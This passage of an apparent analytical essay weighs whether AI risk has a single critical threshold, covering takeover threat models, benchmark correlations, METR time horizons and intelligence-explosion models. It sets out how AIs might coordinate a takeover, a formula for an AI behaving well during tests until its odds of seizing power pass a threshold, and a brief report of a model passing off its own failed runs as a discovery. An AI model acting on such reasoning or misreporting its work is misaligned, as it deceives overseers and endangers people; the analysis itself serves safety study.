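4. If the safety methods then fail, nobody will be left to correct them.

He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. His other examples come from engineering and war. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to receive new software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so NASA could no longer send a correction. NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapors had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

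Yudkowsky argues that the idea of a critical threshold doesn't require an instant takeover or ignoring what people can learn from earlier AIs. By analogy, France learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but when the German army advanced through the Ardennes forest at an ordinary speed, France couldn't go back and extend the line.

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that safety methods have to work on the first critical try. He accuses Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky says he never meant that. They therefore disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still hold for stronger ones, and historical examples can't settle this. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before a fatal update. Carlsmith,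 in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, mentions the moon landing, which engineers got right the first time after practicing on enough similar problems. An AI that deliberately behaves well during tests would make such practice less informative, a problem that rocket engineers don't face.

### Whether there would be one such moment

Carlsmith asks under what conditions there would be a first critical try. He distinguishes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humanity.

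| Advantage | AIs would take over if | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tried alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs agreed to try together | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and limit their secret communication |
| Correlated, short-term | Many AIs seized power separately within a short time | Difficult, since a war or disaster might tempt them all at once |
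| Correlated, long-term | Many AIs did so over a longer time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

The critical try would be a single event only under three rather special conditions. One AI, or a group acting as one, would have to become able to defeat everybody else before any other AI did. People would have to be unable to take that ability away. And the outcome would have to determine what happened with every later AI, perhaps because a safe first system prevented anyone from building a dangerous one. Otherwise, as Carlsmith notes, a more powerful AI might follow and people would have to succeed again. Having many tries isn't reassuring if each failure is fatal, since with a 95% chance of surviving each try, the chance of surviving ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

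The ability to take over also comes in degrees, since an attempt might have a 5% chance of success one year and 40% the next. Yudkowsky argues that behavior could still change abruptly. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L if people caught it, and it has a chance p of success. An attempt pays on average if pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L).

If being caught would be nine times as bad for an AI as success would be good, an AI that reasons this way waits until p, its probability of success, passes 90%. By then, its ability may have risen steadily for years while its behavior stayed perfectly good.

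Waiting to attempt a takeover until it would succeed works only if the AI judges its chances well. Different AIs would have different aims and make different mistakes, so some might try too early and fail. Carlsmith expects that people could learn from catching them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, people lost control of them and survived, though the agents were not attempting a takeover. If a dozen more serious failures came first, each reversible and in a different company, people would have experience of AI that resists them. A dozen such failures in one week might together be a catastrophe, so the experience would help most if they were months apart, with time to repair the damage.

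Partial losses could also add up without anyone treating them as failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence without "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes this one as a slow drift in which institutions stop serving human interests and nobody can effectively reverse the change.

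*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. Historians might give that event a date, but it would be catastrophic because of the damage that had built up before it. Anyone watching only for the first AI able to take over would miss the danger, because the catastrophe might happen without one.

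## Whether measured abilities rise together and whether they jump

A single capability threshold makes sense only if a single quantity can cross it. The temperature of water is one number, so we can ask when it reaches 100 degrees. An AI model has separate scores for mathematics, programming, science and much else, and one number can represent them all only if they rise together.

### One factor behind many tests

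Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he suggested that a single underlying ability, g, explained this. **Factor analysis** measures how well one number can stand in for many scores. Suppose 500 students take five tests. The analyst looks for the weighted total of the five scores that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between students. If every test ranks the students identically, with the same gaps, that total accounts for all of it. If the tests have nothing to do with each other, it accounts for only about a fifth. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

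(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Five tests with correlations of 0.5 therefore give a share of 60%, and correlations of 0.875 would raise it to 90%. The share for people is typically 40–60%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzes the test scores of AI models instead of students. It covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). One factor accounted for 90% of the differences in these models' scores, far more than in people.

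Much of this correlation comes from models improving over time. Later models were better at everything than early ones, and any two things that improve over the same years will correlate, as mobile phones and cancer survival do. When Krakauer subtracted each test's straight-line trend over time, the share fell to 77%. That is still high, so a model that beats the trend in one subject usually beats it in the others. He also found some specialization. Models that did better at graduate science than their overall level would suggest also tended to do better than expected at competition mathematics, but worse at school arithmetic and writing short programs.

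His more surprising result is that the common factor may have weakened. He grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each group, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release dates | Number of models | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

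The last group dates from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The drop from 92% to 64% would matter a great deal if it were reliable, but it comes from comparing eight models with only four. Krakauer warns that four models can't confirm that a second factor exists. Even if four models had random scores on four tests, the largest factor would explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always line up in some direction.

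The tests may also be part of the reason. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of them, so the remaining differences were small and partly noise. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability fairly well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing pool instead of splitting them up, the first factor stayed above 90%.

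Krakauer concludes that AI abilities are diversifying and that models aren't heading toward AGI. His data can't settle this, because correlations between abilities depend on how models compare with one another and don't measure how close any model is to a threshold. Suppose four successive models score 40, 60, 80 and 100 in programming and 10, 30, 50 and 70 in mathematics. A single factor explains all the variation between models, since both scores rise by the same amount each time. But if the human level is 60 in both subjects, the second model reaches it in programming and only the fourth reaches it in mathematics. Machines could also surpass people at everything even if their scores in different subjects didn't rise and fall together.

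Correlated scores make it reasonable to summarize a model with one number, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does by combining many benchmarks into one scale. But the order of the best models depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives early figures in which Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index, a record, but on the software version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

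### The choice of average

Averaging scores for separate abilities is another way to get a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues did this to calculate an AGI score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which gives GPT-5 58%, Fourati (2025) objects to using an ordinary average because it lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another.

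Take a system that scores 90 in reasoning, 90 in knowledge and 0 in long-term memory. Its ordinary average is 60, which looks more than halfway to AGI. Its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 0. Both belong to a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s's are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, and as p falls further the weakest score counts for more and more. The last column of the table shows the same system after its memory has improved from 0 to 30.

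| Average | Scores 90, 90, 0 | Scores 90, 90, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 60 | 70 |
| p = 0.5 | 40 | 66 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 62 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 54 |
| Weakest score only | 0 | 30 |

The improvement in memory raises the ordinary average by only 10 points, but it raises the geometric mean from 0 to 62. The same improvement would therefore look like a sudden breakthrough to someone plotting the geometric mean and like ordinary progress to someone plotting the average.

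Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. For scores of 90, 90 and 0, it is about 17. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. GPT-5's result is less than half its ordinary average, mainly because it scored zero on storing long-term memories.

Fourati's evidence that the stricter score is more accurate is weak. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test, which is closer to the model's stricter score of 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%. But scores on any test depend on how hard its makers made it, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average instead. Strict averages are also very sensitive to zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas work. If that number were 10,000 times larger, but still tiny, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 40%.

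Which average to use depends on whether the work needs every ability. A translator who can't remember last week can still translate a letter, so an ordinary average, which lets one ability make up for another, suits translation. A project manager with the same problem can't manage a project, so a strict average suits that job better.

### Uneven results on real work

Employers usually need every part of a job done properly. Epoch AI applied that standard in October 2026, when it tested six models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, data center research and the design of experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

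Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

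In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index. Two models with nearly the same overall score can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a particular employer.

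Epoch's staff could judge their own work well because they know it, but that work is a small sample from one unusual workplace. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It measures the share of real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, on which human judges consider an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best AI scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a later figure of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. That is a sixfold rise, but judges still considered the AI's work worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

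The unevenness is also becoming harder to describe. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick had the model build a website from a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The site covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but detected none of them itself.

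METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

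### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the **50% time horizon**, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish such a task.

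To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

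The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes, so which model ranks higher depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.5's success rate also falls gradually as tasks get longer. Its curve implies success on about a third of 16-hour tasks, so there is no length at which the model suddenly stops being useful.

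Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the fitted curve rather than the model. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about three and a half times its 80% horizon, instead of eleven times.

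A success rate of 50% also averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage day-long tasks in one field and only five-minute tasks in another. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee would often have been faster.

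### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. They called an ability **emergent** if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost never solved certain arithmetic problems, but versions with about 13 billion parameters or more began to solve them. If AI gains abilities this way, general intelligence might also arrive without warning.

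Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each step is a, its chance of a correct answer is a¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
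| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per step rises fairly evenly, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sharp jumps became steady improvement. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

A sudden rise in a test score doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, but the rise isn't necessarily an illusion. A customer who needs the right total on an invoice can't use a model that gets eight digits out of ten, so for her the model goes from useless to useful somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. Forecasters can often predict the improvement by measuring the separate steps.

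Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one can't say that progress jumped. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they don't measure how much better one is than another. In the table of ten-step problems, the second improvement looks like the jump when measured in percentage points, because it adds 49 and the first adds only 11. The first looks like the jump when measured by ratio, because it multiplies the success rate by about 110 and the second by less than 6.

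The same difficulty affects METR's time horizons, even though time looks like a better scale because an hour is always an hour. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that reached this range could seem to leap ahead after only a small improvement.

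### Steady doubling

METR's time-horizon series, which goes back to models from 2019, is still one of the best places to look for a jump. METR's original paper found that steady doubling fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

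The speed-up is a change in slope, and it doesn't seem equally strong everywhere. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of ability, all focused on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, on which models worked without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. AI's contribution to AI research may be one cause of the faster progress.

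A single model's result sometimes looks like a jump. In early 2026 the longest measured horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, which led Ajeya Cotra to revise her expectations in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced only about 8 hours by then. But METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so 12 hours could easily be on the same trend. The main difficulty is that METR has few long tasks. Even after the expansion that METR (2026) described in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so a few extra successes on those could move a strong model's horizon by hours. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and added longer tasks for the November update.

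The trend is more reliable than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time would stay the same because the error would affect old and new models equally. In every variation of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend could still be distorted if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because those tasks would look too short and more recent models would be further ahead than they seem.

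None of this rules out a future jump. A steady seven-year trend is good evidence about the methods developers used in those years, but people who expect a missing ingredient, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, can say that nobody has found it yet. They still need to explain why it would cause a jump when reasoning models, a major new method, appear in METR's data only as a steeper slope.

### Sudden use after gradual progress

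Steady progress can still produce a sudden change in what people do. Suppose an accountant takes 60 minutes to prepare a report. An AI can draft one almost instantly, but she needs 20 minutes to check it, and if it is wrong she has to write it herself. With a success rate of p, using the AI takes her on average

20 + 60(1 − p) minutes.

With the AI, her average time per report is less than 60 minutes when p, the AI's success rate, is more than a third. At a success rate of 32% she has no reason to use it, and at 35% she should use it for every report. If an error she fails to catch is as bad as losing 600 minutes, she should stop checking the drafts once p passes about 96%. The AI may have improved smoothly for years, but her working habits change twice, each time perhaps within a week.

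Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. How soon and how suddenly AI seems to master a task depends heavily on the standard used, as the strategy game Slay the Spire shows. Over six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of those games but only 17% at the hardest setting, where the best human players win about 85%.

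Average success across many tasks changes much more slowly than success on a single task. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve is as shallow as the one METR first fitted to Opus 4.5, models would take about two years to go from 20% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. The steeper curve that the largest corrections would give shortens this to about 13 months. Because a model always succeeds at some tasks of that length and always fails at others, much of the rise would come from individual tasks going from nearly impossible to routine. An employer could therefore see her own work change suddenly during those two years, even if an economist saw only gradual change across the country.

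Many jobs would change at once only if they required similar levels of ability from AI, or if they all required the same ability that AI lacks, such as long-term memory. A single threshold would make the most sense if one missing ability kept AI from doing most jobs.

Judgment on open-ended work is plausibly such an ability, since it was a weakness in Epoch's tests, METR's tests and Mollick's literature course. But "judgment" may be one word for many skills. Noticing that an experiment has failed, that a chart is cluttered and that a website is boring might improve together, or each might need its own training. Krakauer's benchmarks can't show which is true, because they consist mostly of questions with a correct answer.

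## Whether AI that improves AI creates a turning point

AI could improve steadily for years and still reach a turning point if it became good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

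People now call the process **recursive self-improvement**. An AI could do this by rewriting itself or by helping to build its successor. It would need to be good at AI research, but it wouldn't have to surpass people at everything first and could still be very bad at other work, such as nursing.

Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, also leaves this out, because it assumes that every doubling of computer speed needs the same amount of research. If computers do that research and the first doubling takes two years,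 the next takes one year because the computers now think twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

### The returns parameter

Most recent models concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays the same. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can start using better software almost immediately. The important quantity is the **returns parameter** r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

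Let A be software efficiency and I the total research so far, measured in researcher-years. By the definition of r, A is proportional to Iʳ, so doubling A means multiplying I by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce is twice as large during each doubling as during the previous one. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

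length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

With r = 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency needs about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is only twice as large, so the doubling takes 1.35 times as long. With r = 1.2, it needs about 1.8 times as much research, so it takes 0.89 times as long. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

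| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 65 months | 20 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 6.2 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 3.3 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |

The value r = 1 is a mathematical threshold. Progress keeps speeding up for as long as r is above 1. If r stays below 1, progress slows down forever, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls a "fizzle". But the cases r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 would look almost the same for the first year or two, and they would reach a thousandfold improvement only about 14 months apart.

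Software progress can be very fast for a while even if it then fizzles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the initial speed-up from full automation as a separate parameter from r. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress five times faster overnight, the first doubling would take 0.9 months instead of 4.5. Even with r = 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, software would double five times in about nine months, and only the seventh doubling would take longer than a doubling does today. A government would have to deal with a 32-fold improvement in those nine months.

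### Comparison with a published model

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is the research workforce, λ measures how much faster progress goes with more researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They define r as λ/β. When E is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r, and this is the formula derived above. For other values of λ, the threshold is still r = 1 but the speed is different.

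Their own estimates, averaged across three fields of AI research, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This makes r about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

The value of λ is oddly high, implying that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, which Chan and colleagues also mention. Their explosion still happens if λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, but it is somewhat slower. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about two years.

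### The time between generations

In these equations, software becomes infinitely good in a finite time, about three and a half years when r = 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and he shows that it is partly a result of treating improvement as continuous. In reality, one AI has to build the next, and he calls the time this takes the **generation time**. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur by any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite by then, however fast it grows.

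Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If every generation took exactly three months, and four in a row improved software efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, software would be 32,768 times as efficient after a year. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows an explosion. It also makes each new model a bigger leap from the last, which, as Ord points out, would leave society less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

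Companies could shorten the loop by improving a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much that would help. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily speed up the next, and that checking each new system may take more resources.

Ord also objects that A in these models usually stands for efficiency, so the models describe an explosion in the number of equally clever AI researchers. He treats this as something like a lower bound, because AI could also make itself cleverer. But a million competent physicists in 1905 might not have found relativity, so it is hard to say how much adding researchers would help.

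### Estimates of r and the need for computation

Chan and colleagues average estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central values for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below the threshold, at which progress would fizzle.

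The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. A count that leaves out neighboring fields misses people whose work also drove progress, which could bias the estimate of r in either direction. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training, so the true r would be higher than estimated.

The growth of computing power is a more serious problem, because it makes the estimates too high. Over those years, companies bought far more chips as well as hiring more researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. If the two grew at the same rate and mattered equally, an estimate of 1.4 would be the effect of doubling both, and doubling the researchers alone would give 0.7. In a software explosion only the researchers multiply, so this correction would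 turn a tenfold speed-up into the slowest case in the table.

How much chips matter depends on how researchers test ideas. A trick that helps a small model may fail in a large one. If a useful experiment needs 1% of the computation of the company's largest training run, a company that uses as much computation for experiments as for that run can do only 100 of them, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient algorithms don't raise this number by themselves, because they let the company train a stronger model on the same chips, and the experiments then need stronger models too. Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis Chan and colleagues cite, found that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to keep pace with the largest model in this way, at least on the limited data available. If small experiments predict large results well, the same chips can support more and more tests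 as algorithms improve. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and AI might get better at it.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments because the historical record can't be used to tell which of these possibilities is right. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computation and compare what they discover.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

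The best direct evidence about AI improving AI comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

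METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

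Different ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the reduction. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of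 bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about bottlenecks, the point on which the two sides disagree.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress depends on software and training computation. Suppose software used to provide 60% of progress and computation 40%. For the total to double from 100 to 200 while computation still provides 40, software has to provide 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Discovering better software takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, making software progress 2.7 times faster takes about seven times as much labor (2.7²). Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten, since ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's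 staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra considers this alarming because the researchers' speed may soon rise much further. But in her calculation, labor that is effectively ten times faster only doubles the pace, which suggests that other factors strongly limit progress. She assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, the same assumption that reduced r from 1.4 to 0.7 above.

Other measures also show that speeding up part of the work isn't the same as speeding up progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the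 extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. AI that does well on tidy tasks may therefore contribute much less to research than its scores suggest.

### Chan and colleagues and their critics

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue roughly as follows:

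1. AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.
2. Full automation would create an enormous workforce.
3. This workforce would build better AI, which would expand the workforce again.
4. The evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, shortages of computation and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs.
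5. An explosion is therefore possible, and governments should prepare for one.

OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, by one estimate. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. It also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If the company had 100,000 chips for testing ideas, 200 AI researchers would have to share each one.

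Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they are probably getting close. They also say they have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. Data may be less of an obstacle in AI research than in biology, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

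Six researchers, including the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi and the computer scientist Julian Togelius, replied in November in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They object that Chan and colleagues never specify how AI research must progress to produce an explosion. Progress depends on many things, including model design, hardware, data and training environments, and any of them could become a bottleneck. There could also be unforeseen bottlenecks, such as a missing breakthrough in cognitive science. The six researchers conclude that expecting AGI soon is "pure speculation" and that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be vanishingly small.

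Their point about unknown bottlenecks is right, and it applies to every model described here, because the equations contain only the obstacles that somebody put into them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that forecasters can't fit a model to past cases of recursive improvement, because there are none.

But not knowing whether there are bottlenecks is a reason to be uncertain about an explosion, not to give it a probability near zero. To show that an explosion is very unlikely, Hattiangadi and colleagues would need evidence that some bottleneck exists and that AI can't get around it. The best candidate is the dependence on experiments, which they don't discuss.

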